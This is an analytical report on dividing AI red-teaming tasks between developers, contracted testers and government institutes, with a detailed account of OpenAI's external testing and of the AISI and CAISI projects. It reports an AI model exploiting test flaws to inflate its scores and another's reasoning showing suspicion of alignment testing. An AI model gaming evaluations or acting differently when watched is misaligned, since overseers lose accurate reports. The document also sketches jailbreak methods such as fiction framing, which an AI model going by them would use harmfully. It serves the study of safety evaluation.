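# How adversarial testing of AI systems is divided between developers and outside red teams

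## The tasks in an adversarial test and who can do them

Adversarial testing of an AI system means trying to make the system fail on purpose, to find its flaws before someone with worse intentions does. The people or programs that attack the system are the red team, and the people who defend or repair it are the blue team. Companies that build AI models run these tests themselves, and they also hire experts and invite government institutes to do so. Academics and hobbyists test the models too, with or without the companies' approval. People disagree about how to divide the work among these groups, and much of the disagreement is about tasks other than the attack.

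The colours in "red team" and "blue team" come from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces them to 1812, when the Prussian army adopted a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, kept the colours for its Cold War simulations, with red as the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work.

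The term "red team" is used more loosely in AI than in computer security. A security red team tries to break into a particular network or building. An AI red team usually tries to get a model to produce something its developer does not want. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found at a workshop of specialists that people also use the term for measuring what a model can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* distinguishes red teaming, which stress-tests specific safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from causing harm), from expert probing, in which specialists try out a model and give their view of its capabilities.

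In an invented example, a company has built a chat assistant for a chain of pharmacies, and the assistant must never help a customer forge a prescription. It has two safeguards. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests, and a separate filter scans every answer before the customer sees it. The company hires three testers for two weeks and asks them to try to get the text chat, but not the telephone version, to help with forgery. These limits are the test's scope. The testers' access, meaning what they can see and use, includes the same chat window that customers will use and a log that shows which safeguard blocked each attempt.

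One tester asks the model outright how to forge a prescription, and it refuses. She then asks for a scene from a novel in which a character forges one. The model writes it with usable detail, and the filter lets it through as fiction. The trick works seven times out of ten. A pharmacist and two engineers rate the flaw as serious. The engineers retrain the model and adjust the filter, and the tester tries ten more times without success. The company releases the assistant and publishes a paragraph about the test.

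Ten failures in a row don't prove that the trick has stopped working. If it still worked one time in ten, and each try were independent of the others, she would see ten straight failures about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). More generally, CSET says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. The result also applies only to the version she tested. The next update to the model may make the trick work again, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a fresh assessment.

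### Nine tasks

The attack took most of the two weeks, but it was one of nine tasks, and the company could have assigned several of the others to someone else.

| Task | What someone has to decide or do | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Naming the threats | Which harms to look for, and who might cause them | Anyone who knows the system or the harm |
| 2. Setting the scope | What testers may examine, by what methods, for how long | Usually the developer; a government or contest organiser can negotiate it |
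| 3. Choosing the testers | Who takes part | The developer, another body, or nobody if the test is open to all |
| 4. Granting access | What testers can see and use | The developer, unless the system is already public or a law compels access |
| 5. Attacking | Making the system fail | Anyone with access and skill |
| 6. Judging severity | Whether a result counts as a failure, and how bad it is | The developer, the tester or a separate panel |
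| 7. Repairing | Changing the model or its safeguards | The developer, for any model it keeps on its own servers |
| 8. Deciding on release | Whether the system goes out, and with what limits | The developer, unless a law gives a regulator a say |
| 9. Publishing | What the public learns | Whoever holds the findings and is free to talk |

Developers already treat several of these as separate decisions. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists the threat model, the scope, the team's members, the versions of the model that testers get and the format of what they submit.

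Testers can easily skip naming the threats, because they can just start typing and see what happens. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticises AI red teams for doing roughly that when they look at the model alone, overlook easier routes to the same harm, or guess at dangers without intelligence about real attackers. In the pharmacy example, a forger who can copy a genuine prescription from a photograph has little use for the assistant. A red team that had asked about forgers first might have spent its two weeks on something else.

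A test's scope can then exclude a threat that has already been identified. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. It found that Google defines four categories of prompt-based attack but accepts only three in its reward programme. Complaints about content go to a separate channel. CSET sees a broader problem of the same kind, because most exercises test a model in isolation, while many of the harms people worry about arise in the larger system around it.

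How much a tester can learn from an attack depends on access. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that an outsider who gets no answer from a commercial model often cannot tell why. A filter may have blocked the question, the model may have declined to answer, or the interface may have cut the reply short. The log in the pharmacy test records which of these happened, and only the company could have supplied that log. Deeper access can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data and the staff who built it.

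Someone may do much of the work in a test and still decide very little. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the computers, data, money and model access the test requires. Its main example is a joint exercise of government AI institutes in 2025. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and are listed as co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model. The paper also codes twelve African evaluation projects from public records. In that sample, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were never more than partially independent. The sample is small and public records may be incomplete, but the distinction doesn't depend on the count, because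 whoever supplies the access can withdraw it.

Judging severity takes different skills from attacking. In the forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck separates generating facts about a system from analysing what the evidence means overall, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. For example, a tester may establish that a filter can be bypassed. How dangerous this is depends on who would use the method and what other obstacles they would face, and the tester may know nothing about either.

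Most developers test their models in order to fix the flaws, though repair often gets less attention than the attack. Majumdar and colleagues want companies to track each finding, rank it, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. They argue that red teaming without these steps becomes a performance. The person who finds a flaw usually cannot fix it, at least in a model that runs on the company's servers. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop on outside testing, reports that Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon University's AI security response team, called for more coordination between the people who find flaws and those who fix them.

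Developers currently control most of these tasks. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the companies building the most advanced models largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Several of these writers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a stake in a larger role for outsiders. Their description is still hard to dispute for unreleased models, because only the developer can give outsiders access.

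### Three degrees of independence

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues place testers on a spectrum. First-party testing is done in-house, second-party testing is done by outsiders under contract, and third-party testing is independent of the developer. In a talk on the same theme, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) names OpenAI's network of outside red teamers and the UK AI Security Institute as examples of second parties. The institute is a government body, but it fits this category if the test is whether the developer invited the tester in. On this reading, a third party is any user, journalist, researcher or hacker who examines a system without needing the developer's invitation.

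The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, uses "third-party" more broadly than Longpre does. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) applies the term to assessors whom a developer engages, most of whom would be second parties in Longpre's scheme. A company can therefore announce a third-party assessment even if it chose the assessor and wrote the contract. This report uses "third-party" in Longpre's stricter sense.

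Outside testers need more than independence from the developer. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluation requires freedom to choose methods and report findings without undue influence, the practical capacity to run and repeat tests, and institutions that last long enough to continue the work. A graduate student with a public chat account may have plenty of freedom but little practical capacity or lasting institutional support. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work on the developer's premises for a period, get much better access.

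### What insiders and outsiders each do well

Insiders are useful testers because they know how the model was trained, where its safeguards are weak and which complaints have come up before. They can also start early. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to begin when someone first proposes a product, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and outsiders are not normally involved at that stage. When an insider finds a flaw, the person who can fix it may be a close colleague.

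Insiders lack distance from the systems they test, and there are too few of them. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told the Stanford HAI workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". A team that shares the designers' assumptions will also tend to miss the same problems. Even a scrupulous team struggles with coverage. Longpre praises the companies' internal teams, but he estimated in 2025 that about a billion people used these systems, in tens of languages, and he doubted that the teams had a fluent speaker of each.

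Outsiders bring expertise that a software company has little reason to keep on staff, for example in biological weapons or in areas where the relevant facts are classified. The Frontier Model Forum agrees but insists that outside assessment complements internal work and does not replace it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues also list flaws that researchers outside the companies found after release, including attacks in languages with little training data and ways to remove a model's safety training through the customisation services that companies sell.

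Another argument for using outside testers is credibility. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Buyers have some reason to discount a developer's good report on its own system, but the same concern applies to outsiders the developer hired. NTIA's *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, quotes three campaign groups that criticize rules for leaving key tasks to industry, and their criticism covers contracted auditors as well as internal ones.

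Outside testers often have little information and little time. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting what evaluators can learn about a model and setting very short deadlines. An outsider who does not know the list of known flaws may spend a week rediscovering one of them. Uninvited testers also risk losing their accounts, since a developer can close them for breaking its terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report, from informal discussions with other researchers, that this risk pushes people towards safer and less important problems. Some of the developers' caution is reasonable, because giving a tester a model's weights, or a version without safeguards, creates another way for it to leak.

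These considerations bear more directly on who should do the tasks around an attack than on who should attack, which they don't settle. Knowledge of the system matters most for access and repair, where the developer is hard to replace anyway. The developer has an interest in how severe a flaw is judged to be and in what gets published, so independence matters most for those tasks.

### What the tester gains by

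Testers can compete or cooperate with a system's developers, whether they work for the same company or outside it. In a competitive arrangement, the tester gains by defeating the other side, whether for a prize, for a score or because opposing it is the assignment. In a cooperative arrangement, the tester and the developer share information and measure their success by how much the system improves. For example, a company's own red team can compete with its engineers for a bonus, and an outside laboratory can work with those engineers as a partner.

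Suppose the company in the pharmacy assistant example pays $200 for each successful attack. The tester discovers that the model will describe forgery in a novel. She then tries a film script, a song, a school play and so on, and files twenty reports worth $4,000, all about the same flaw. She leaves out the sixty attempts that the model refused because the company doesn't pay for those. She also has a reason to argue that each report is a separate discovery. The company can refuse to pay for duplicates, but someone then has to decide which reports count as duplicates.

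Suppose the company instead pays her a flat fee and asks her to help with the repair. She writes a single, far more useful report. It explains that the model refuses direct requests but complies when they are phrased as a piece of writing, and it includes the sixty refusals, which help the engineers see what separates the requests the model refuses from those it answers. But she has little reason to look for a second flaw once she has found the first, and after helping to design the fix, she would probably like it to work. If she hopes for another contract, she may also soften her wording.

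Majumdar and colleagues object to red teaming as a hunt for "gotcha" flags. They prefer a joint inquiry into what could go wrong, and they point to purple teaming in computer security, where red and blue teams work together. Rewards for individual finds, however, are already used in software security. Longpre says that Google alone paid researchers $12 million in a single year for finding problems in its software, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that such payments improve security.

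That evidence comes mostly from ordinary software, where it is usually clear whether an attack succeeded. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues note that AI models have no such clear line between exploited and unexploited states. The novel trick worked seven times in ten, and most sponsors would pay for it. A trick that worked once in five hundred tries would be harder to price, and a tester paid per finding would have an incentive to report the one success and leave out the 499 failures.

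## OpenAI's external red teaming campaigns

OpenAI pays its outside red teamers for their time, so they earn nothing extra for reporting the same flaw repeatedly. It also decides when to test, who takes part and what happens to the findings. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, published in November 2024 by Lama Ahmad and three colleagues at OpenAI, describes the procedure. Its examples include the image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 and several language models, from GPT-4 to o1. Since Ahmad and her colleagues were writing about their own employer, their account is a better guide to how OpenAI designs these tests than to how well the tests work.

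### The steps of a campaign

A campaign starts with what OpenAI calls threat modelling, in which its staff identify the threats. They draw on early test results, past problems with the company's content rules and the ways they expect people to use the model. Ahmad and colleagues want each area of testing to address the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In cybersecurity, for example, testers might ask whether the model makes it easier to find exploitable bugs or to write a phishing message aimed at a particular person.

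OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen early results that outsiders haven't. Outside experts join later and can refine or widen the list, according to OpenAI's summary *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). This order saves time, but it means the outsiders respond to a list that OpenAI has already drafted. A harm that nobody at OpenAI has thought of gets onto the list only if an invited expert raises it and the staff agree.

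OpenAI picks testers whose expertise matches the areas it wants tested. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to misleading images and to bias in how the model depicted people. OpenAI also considers where testers live and which languages they speak. The testers may be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms. In the DALL-E campaigns, red teamers got sexual images past the safeguards by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.

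The third decision, also OpenAI's, is which version of the model to hand over. Ahmad and colleagues compare four.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | The model's early abilities, in time to influence later training | How the product will behave, and some abilities that only appear after further training |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | How the finished system will behave |
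| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether refusals and filters hold up together | Some protections that start with real use, such as action against abusive accounts |
| After release | How the whole system behaves for customers | The chance to fix a flaw before the public has access |

Testing an early version may therefore reveal a serious flaw that no longer exists at launch. Testers who only get the finished product may learn little about what the model could do without its filters. OpenAI accepts in the paper that deeper access helps with some research, including attempts to draw out everything a model can do. But it judges, as the developer, that these four kinds of access are enough for outsiders to assess the risks of releasing a model.

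OpenAI also writes the instructions and supplies the interface, and testers decide what to try within those limits. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it tends to leave the instructions open so that testers can explore. In a more structured test, it may specify the subject, the imagined attacker and the format of the results. The interface also affects what testers can do. Those with API access can send thousands of requests automatically, while those using the ordinary chat product see roughly what a customer would see. A third kind of interface shows several answers side by side and asks set questions about them, which gives OpenAI more structured data but leaves testers less freedom to explore.

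External testers usually report in a set format. A report may contain the prompt, the model's answer, a category, a risk level (such as low, medium or high) and a note on how the tester chose that level. The tester makes the first judgement of severity, but OpenAI makes the final one. After the campaign, its staff work out whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and companies may disagree about what is acceptable. They promise to consider the results carefully but describe no panel or appeal for settling disagreements.

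Red teamers found some problems that no policy covered because nobody had expected them. For example, GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. This could help fraudsters and would unsettle ordinary users. OpenAI used the red teamers' recordings to build safeguards, and an automatic check that detects when the model departs from the approved voices.

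The last step is to turn findings into repeatable tests, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3. A language model in that system rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. Red teamers found gaps involving misinformation, sexual images and self-harm. OpenAI chose some of these areas and had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own. A classifier built on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model had refused each bad request or rewritten it well enough. OpenAI can easily rerun such a test after an update, which partly addresses the risk that an old flaw will return, as it might in the pharmacy assistant. But the test covers only attacks similar to known ones, and OpenAI used its own model both to write the variations and to grade the results.

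### The limits that OpenAI admits

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this kind of red teaming. It takes a lot of money and staff time, so smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale. Testers have to think like attackers and read or look at disturbing material, which can harm them psychologically. Their findings can also help real attackers if leaked. Outsiders who see a model early may gain an advantage in their own research or business, a problem the paper calls "picking early winners".

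The last limit on their list is likely to grow, because as models get better at science, testers need more expertise to tell whether an answer is dangerous or merely sounds impressive. More robust models also take longer to break. The paper suggests that automated attackers could do some of the work. According to OpenAI, earlier automated attackers tended to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that failed, so the company tried training an attacking model with one reward for success and another for differing from its past attempts. This may produce more attacks, but someone still has to judge whether the answers are dangerous.

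Ahmad and colleagues leave OpenAI's own control over the test out of their list of limits. This is odd, because they give independent assessment as one of four reasons for using outsiders and say that outsiders reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". They conclude that red teaming needs thresholds specified from outside and some way of holding people accountable for the risks it uncovers, but none of the steps they describe provides either.

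### What testers may publish

OpenAI engaged outside experts to test DALL-E 2 in early 2022. In those years, it selected testers separately for each exercise before major launches. OpenAI itself published details of the DALL-E 2 work. In its later descriptions of that exercise, it does not mention any right for the experts to publish their own findings.

OpenAI announced the Red Teaming Network in 2023 to replace these single engagements with a standing pool of testers. Anyone could apply until 1 December of that year, with or without prior experience in AI. OpenAI would choose the members and then select from them for each project, so a member might work as little as five hours in a year. Members could still publish their own research, but their work for the network came under a non-disclosure agreement and could stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI noted that it had itself published many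 red teaming findings. The public could therefore learn what testers had found, but mostly through what OpenAI chose to publish and how it described the findings.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes a wider range of outside work. Some organisations designed and ran their own evaluations on early versions of a model. For GPT-5, these included tests of long autonomous tasks, deception and offensive hacking. Some evaluators received versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Subject experts also tried the models on their own biological scenarios and scored how much the models' answers would help a novice.

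Outsiders have also reviewed OpenAI's methods without repeating the tests. The company used this form of assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user might achieve, and few outside organisations have the computers or skill to do the same. Reviewers spent several weeks on the evidence and recommended changes. OpenAI decided which recommendations to adopt and published those decisions, with its reasons for rejecting the others.

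OpenAI says it offers to pay all these assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. It also reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One of the contract excerpts at the end of the post allows testers to publish non-commercial research if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model not yet available to the public and the terms of the contract itself.

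A second excerpt is looser. It lifts confidentiality from non-commercial publications about the publicly released version and, after two years, from most other information, but never from trade secrets. The first exception is of little use to someone who tested a special version without safeguards, because that version is never released to the public. Testers with deeper access can therefore find more, but they need OpenAI's approval for more of what they publish.

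Outside organisations have published detailed reports with OpenAI's approval under this system. OpenAI cites work on GPT-5 by METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Irregular, a security company, as well as a report on o1 by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. The published reports can't show what OpenAI's reviewers asked the evaluators to remove, or whether anyone gave up on a report that the company wouldn't approve.

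OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) describes what a good report should contain. It recommends that evaluators state the claim they are testing and describe the harness, meaning the tools, memory and control software through which the model works. It also recommends that they give the budget in time, money and attempts, and explain how they looked for misleading results. In one example, METR's test of GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those the figure fell to about 6 hours.

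Access to the model's reasoning also mattered in Apollo's testing of GPT-5.5. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. In 52% of those samples, however, its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to doubt the reassuring result.

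The playbook gives testers no new right to publish any of this. It recommends disclosure "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which leaves the contract terms unchanged. It does increase OpenAI's influence over testing methods. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those measuring capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This is reasonable because a clumsy setup can make a capable model look weak. But evaluators who run only the baseline may all overlook the same behaviour, so they also need time to try their own setups.

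### Pressure on the people who test

OpenAI's documents describe how the company intends its campaigns to work, but evidence about everyday practice comes from other sources. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company staff, hired testers, university researchers and an outside expert on risk. Ren, Cheon and Li found them through professional and social networks, then asked them to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. Two coders looked for recurring themes in the transcripts. A sample like this can show how a problem comes about, but not how common it is in China or at OpenAI.

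Much of the trouble came from starting late. Eleven participants said red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release, when a serious flaw is expensive to fix. One hired tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win. Another said angry leaders ordered his team to stop after it got into the back end of a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. Both men worked for outside firms, so hiring outsiders evidently doesn't remove the pressure to hold back if their employer wants to keep the client happy.

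Differences in seniority made this worse. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some organisations also did only as much as a regulator was likely to check. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would aim to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst. Ren and colleagues call this "mediocracy".

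Familiarity is a subtler problem. According to a university researcher, red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines and try attacks it is already defended against. Ren and colleagues observe something similar when defenders see the list of risks early: they prepare for exactly those risks, which puts pressure on the red team to come up with something new. The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from the outside expert, whose manager had told his group to use their imagination because the engineers would already have fixed anything documented online.

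The account is still plausible, and preparing for known risks isn't bad in itself. If the pharmacy assistant's engineers learn that testers will ask for scenes from novels, they can block that trick before any customer tries it. The assistant will then do well on the test, but the result will show little about how it handles requests for film scripts, and a manager who sees only the result may take it as evidence about the whole system. Ren and colleagues still think lists of risks can help red teamers compare strategies and find blind spots, so it makes sense to control who sees a list and when, and to include some tests that aren't based on it.

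### Estimating what both teams missed

Sharing a list early can also spoil a way of estimating how many flaws remain. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. Researchers catch some animals, mark them and release them, then later catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If most are, the population is probably small.

Software engineers borrowed capture-recapture for inspections, where several people separately check the same document or code for defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates this use to 1992, and *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) credits researchers at Bell Labs with being first. A defect that two inspectors both find is treated like a recaptured animal.

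Suppose an inside team finds 20 flaws in an AI system, an outside team finds 15, and 5 of the flaws are found by both. The outside team has found a quarter of the inside team's flaws. If it is equally good at finding the flaws the inside team missed, its 15 flaws are about a quarter of the total, so the total is about 60. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws and share m of them, the estimated total is N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

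Now suppose the outsiders begin with the insiders' list in their hands. They again report 15 flaws, but 12 of them are shared.

| | Teams search separately | Outsiders start from the insiders' list |
|---|---|---|
| Found by insiders | 20 | 20 |
| Found by outsiders | 15 | 15 |
| Found by both | 5 | 12 |
| Known in total | 30 | 23 |
| Estimated total | 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 | 20 × 15 / 12 = 25 |
| Estimated still hidden | 30 | 2 |

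The estimate of hidden flaws has dropped from 30 to 2, although nobody has changed the system. A manager who saw only the second column might well approve the release.

The formula requires the two searches to be independent. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, derive it by giving each inspector a fixed chance of finding any defect, p₁ for one and p₂ for the other. With N defects, the inspectors should find about Np₁ and Np₂, with about Np₁p₂ in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives N. The number in common is Np₁p₂ only if one inspector finding a defect doesn't change the other's chance of finding it.

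The list breaks that condition. Suppose the system has 60 flaws. When the outsiders search separately, they find 5 of the 20 that the insiders know and 10 of the 40 that the insiders don't, or 25% of each group. With the list, they find 12 of the 20 known flaws (60%) but only 3 of the other 40 (7.5%). The formula wrongly applies the 60% rate to all the flaws in the system.

Independence in this sense is hard to achieve even when the teams never speak, because some flaws are easier to find than others. If 20 of the 60 flaws are obvious and 40 are obscure, and each team finds 60% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones, then each team finds 16 flaws, of which an average of 7.6 are shared. The formula would then give a total of about 34, little more than half the true number.

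In studies of software inspection, capture-recapture estimates of the number of defects tended to be too low. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) found this when they tested several versions of the method on real requirements documents in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. With fewer than four inspectors, the estimates were also rather inaccurate. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, link underestimates to unmet assumptions. El-Emam and Laitenberger had more encouraging results for two inspectors. In their simulations, a variant of the formula led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than the usual practice of never doing so.

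In AI red teaming, the estimate also depends on which findings, such as the pharmacy tester's twenty reports, count as duplicates. It is best treated as a rough warning, and a low estimate of hidden flaws is reassuring only if readers know how the teams searched.

Telling outsiders to avoid everything the insiders have found causes the opposite error. If the teams share only one flaw, the estimate jumps to 300, and if they share none, the formula gives no answer. A developer that wanted a usable figure could let the outsiders search first, collect their findings and only then show them the insiders' list, so that they could spend the remaining time looking for flaws not on it. OpenAI's instructions may instead tell testers about known limitations and priority areas at the start. This spares them some duplicate work, but the estimate depends on duplicate findings, so a company that wants an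 estimate has to accept some repeated work.

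## Joint testing with government institutes and with a rival company

A company that keeps its inside and outside teams apart can estimate what both have missed, but its engineers wait longer for the outsiders' findings. In 2025 OpenAI took the opposite approach with two government bodies, whose staff reported flaws as they found them. These were the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, also tested each other's models.

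### The institutes' work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

The US and UK institutes had already tested OpenAI's o1 shortly before its release in December 2024. According to NIST, they had access to the model for a limited period, ran separate but complementary tests and gave OpenAI the findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes longer projects, in which the institutes kept testing while OpenAI made fixes.

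CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped its staff understand how the system was built, and they attacked the product after its release in July. They found two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. In certain circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

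CAISI thought at first that the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. Its team included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and they got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

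AISI's project started in May and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. Its staff tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that unlock a range of forbidden answers. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. AISI's staff could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

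The teams met roughly once a week, and AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies or trained its filters further. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration, which meant harmful content could get in or out without triggering moderation. A tester who looked only at the model would probably have missed them.

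OpenAI's policies defined what counted as biological misuse, and its staff triaged AISI's reports. Both tasks affect what such a project can find. AISI chose the attacks, and OpenAI built special configurations for AISI in response to earlier results.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how exposed the public was, because AISI had tools and information that real attackers lack. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without them. OpenAI says that by the end of the project, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Universal attacks still existed, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that it would probably notice and ban anyone else who tried. That depends on whether it can connect the attempts, which an attacker might spread over many accounts.

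These results support the claim that cooperation speeds up repair, though less strongly than OpenAI suggests. The one-day fix shows that its engineers can move fast when someone gives them a working demonstration, but an uninvited researcher could also have supplied that demonstration, since CAISI attacked a product that was already on sale. But nobody outside the company could have tested the unreleased safeguards or the monitors' reasoning without its help. OpenAI also ran three other campaigns on its biological safeguards, with more than 5,000 hours of testing, so AISI's work can't explain all of the improvement.

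Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to its systems. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, a news report on both companies' accounts, describes one universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the jailbreak. A developer is more likely to make such a large repair if the testers can explain why the design fails, which requires them to know the design.

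### What the institutes share and what they keep back

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the OpenAI project, sets out what the institute needs from developers. The institute asks for a version of the model without trained refusals, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and permission to train the model further. It also wants regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, and the company's own test results for calibration.

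AISI also asks developers for enough time to test. Its quickest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, while full expert red teaming can take several weeks. A developer that hands over the finished model ten days before launch therefore doesn't leave enough time for the most thorough work. AISI was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it didn't yet know how similar the two would have to be.

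AISI wants guarantees that the developer won't log its tests. An institute usually has to send its questions through the developer's servers, where staff could read and keep them. If engineers then trained the model on those questions, it would do well on the next test without necessarily being safer, like the pharmacy assistant whose engineers knew about the novel trick in advance.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which both governments belong, gave similar advice in its July 2026 guidance. It recommends keeping test questions, answers or both private so that models don't learn them in training. It also advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, record every change to the procedure and its effect, and check a sample of automated grades against human ones. Those records let outsiders judge whether a test was fair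 without seeing the questions.

Keeping a test secret makes sense when it measures a model, but engineers can do little with a red team's findings unless they can see the attack. The network's guidance covers only automated evaluations, not red teaming, so it doesn't address when to share an attack with the developer. AISI still wants to work out with companies how much they need to know to trust its results and fix the flaws, without revealing its full testing method. It was also still deciding how to tell developers about findings that bear on national security.

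In the 2025 project, AISI gave OpenAI a set of universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI used it both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. A good score on that set is therefore weaker evidence about the safeguards as a whole than the results of AISI's continued search for new attacks.

An institute could better measure whether a repair worked by holding some attacks back. If it had twenty, it could give the company ten and try the other ten after the repair. If all ten disclosed attacks then failed but eight of the others still worked, the company would have blocked the examples without fixing the underlying weakness. However, the ten withheld attacks would stay open in the meantime, which is hard to justify for long if they concern biological weapons. OpenAI doesn't mention holding any attacks back in its account.

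AISI also protects its judgement by writing much of the evaluation in advance. Before it gets access to a model, its staff document and approve the experiments, the scoring and a draft of the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. The exact prompts can change later. AISI prepares this way mainly to save time and leave room for quality checks, but it also makes it hard for the institute or the developer to change what counts as a bad result after seeing one.

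A tester who keeps the questions secret can still care about the result. AISI wants both to verify companies' claims independently and to be a "constructive partner" that helps them improve. After three months of weekly meetings, a tester who judges the final safeguards is partly judging the effect of her own advice, like the pharmacy tester who helped design the fix. AISI's favourable view of OpenAI's safeguards may be right, but it would be more convincing coming from a team that hadn't helped with the repairs. AISI says the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

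### Two rivals test each other's models

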